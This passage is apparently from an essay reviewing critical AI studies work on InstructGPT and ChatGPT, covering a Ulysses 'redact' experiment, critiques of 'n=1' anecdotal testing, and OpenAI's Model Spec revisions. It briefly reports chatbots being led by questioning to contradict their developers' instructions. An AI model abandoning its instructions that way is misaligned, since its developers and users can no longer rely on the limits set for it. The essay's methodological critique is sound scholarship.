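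In their view, language models partly fulfil this programme. A model acquires structure from statistics, but the structure consists of unlabelled numbers and may not match any category that people use. They contrast this with WordNet, a database in which researchers have recorded which words are synonyms, opposites or more general terms. WordNet resembles the ontologies of Magee's early career. Developers of a language model have no such list to edit, so they can only make some outputs more probable and others less.

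To see what norms ChatGPT had absorbed, Hristova and colleagues gave it the opening of James Joyce's *Ulysses* and repeatedly asked it to "redact" the text according to its own rules. "Buck Mulligan" became "Person A", then "Entity A", "Entity" and "Being". The final version kept the grammar but lost nearly every specific detail. Joyce's "stately, plump" character, who comes from the stairhead with a bowl of lather, became an entity that "emanated from a location, in control of an element".

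When they asked for literary fiction based on this skeleton, ChatGPT wrote about a pirate captain, a spectral figure in a forest and a phantom with a lantern. They suggest that it defaulted to genres that are common online. They say they include four such versions, but the "fantasy" and "sorcery" passages in the article are identical, so one is presumably a copying error.

A larger problem with the experiment is the word "redact", which in English usually means to remove sensitive details. ChatGPT's first list of changes even referred to "sensitive information". The team deliberately left the word undefined to imitate casual use, but without a second run using "edit" or "proofread", nobody can tell whether ChatGPT tends to flatten Joyce or was just following the instruction.

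Their observations about users don't depend on this experiment. People were changing how they wrote to suit the machine, and some shared long prompts that looked like computer code, with invented commands and menus. The paper cites a study of medical questions which suggested that such prompts worked no better than ordinary sentences. Hristova and colleagues count these changes in writing as alignment too, because users are adjusting to the model while developers adjust the model to users.

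Magee and his co-authors object that developers reduce a complicated social matter to a few single-word principles and then to numbers, though they say they do not consider alignment efforts misguided. Their objection is literally true of InstructGPT, whose reward model gave each answer a single score, however many qualities the contractors had weighed.

### How much can a few conversations prove?

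All of this work belongs to critical AI studies, in which scholars from the humanities and social sciences examine AI systems. Offert and Dhaliwal (2025), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, fault the field for relying on "n=1 experiments", in which a critic types in a question, gets a foolish answer and judges the system by it, though the system might answer differently a minute later. Offert and Dhaliwal call this "humanities red teaming", after the practice of hiring people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. The results also go out of date. Image generators used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, and critiques that depended on this flaw no longer held once developers fixed it.

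Magee and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They write that randomness limits how far anyone could reproduce their interviews, and that their exchanges are "closer in spirit to fictocriticism or speculative media analysis", fictocriticism being writing that mixes fiction with criticism. This is a fair defence of the psychoanalytic reading, which should be judged by whether it helps people notice things, but a poor defence of the paper's claims about how often something happens. For instance, they write that their questions would "invariably" lead the bots to contradict their instructions, and a reader would want to know how many interviews that covers. They found similar behaviour in a newer version of InstructGPT, which gives the claim a little more support.

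The objection largely doesn't apply to the arithmetic test in *Truth machines*, which used 100 trials per model and included comparison equations. It does apply to the *Ulysses* experiment, because Hristova and colleagues repeated the request many times but started each round from the output of the last. The rounds therefore form one long sample rather than several independent ones.

Offert and Dhaliwal want critics to treat even the best anecdote as one sample from a range of possible outputs. They do not ask the humanities to copy technical benchmarks or give up close reading. For the three bots, critics could run each interview a hundred times, count how often the bot abandons its instruction, and then closely read a typical conversation and an untypical one.

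They also object to calling AI models black boxes, since every model has a history that critics can study. *Structured Like a Language Model* meets this standard, because much of it follows OpenAI's own account of how the company hired, trained and checked its contractors. Hristova and colleagues call ChatGPT a black box, but they had less choice because OpenAI had kept its data and algorithms secret.

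### After InstructGPT

InstructGPT dates from 2022, and some of its faults disappeared within months. In November of that year it answered the researchers that an aircraft's black box is black, but by January 2023 ChatGPT correctly answered orange. OpenAI's stated aims have also changed. In May 2024 it first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and built it around objectives, rules and defaults. On October 29, 2026, in "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI", OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI expects models to use judgement where instructions don't cover a situation.

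The complaint about single-word principles is therefore weaker than it was, at least when applied to OpenAI's current written guidelines. The argument about who decides how models behave still applies, because OpenAI sets the firm boundaries within which its models serve users. The conflict between the company's rules and the user's wishes, which Magee and colleagues described as transference, also remains. A developer can decide which should take priority, but only repeated testing will show how often the model follows that decision.
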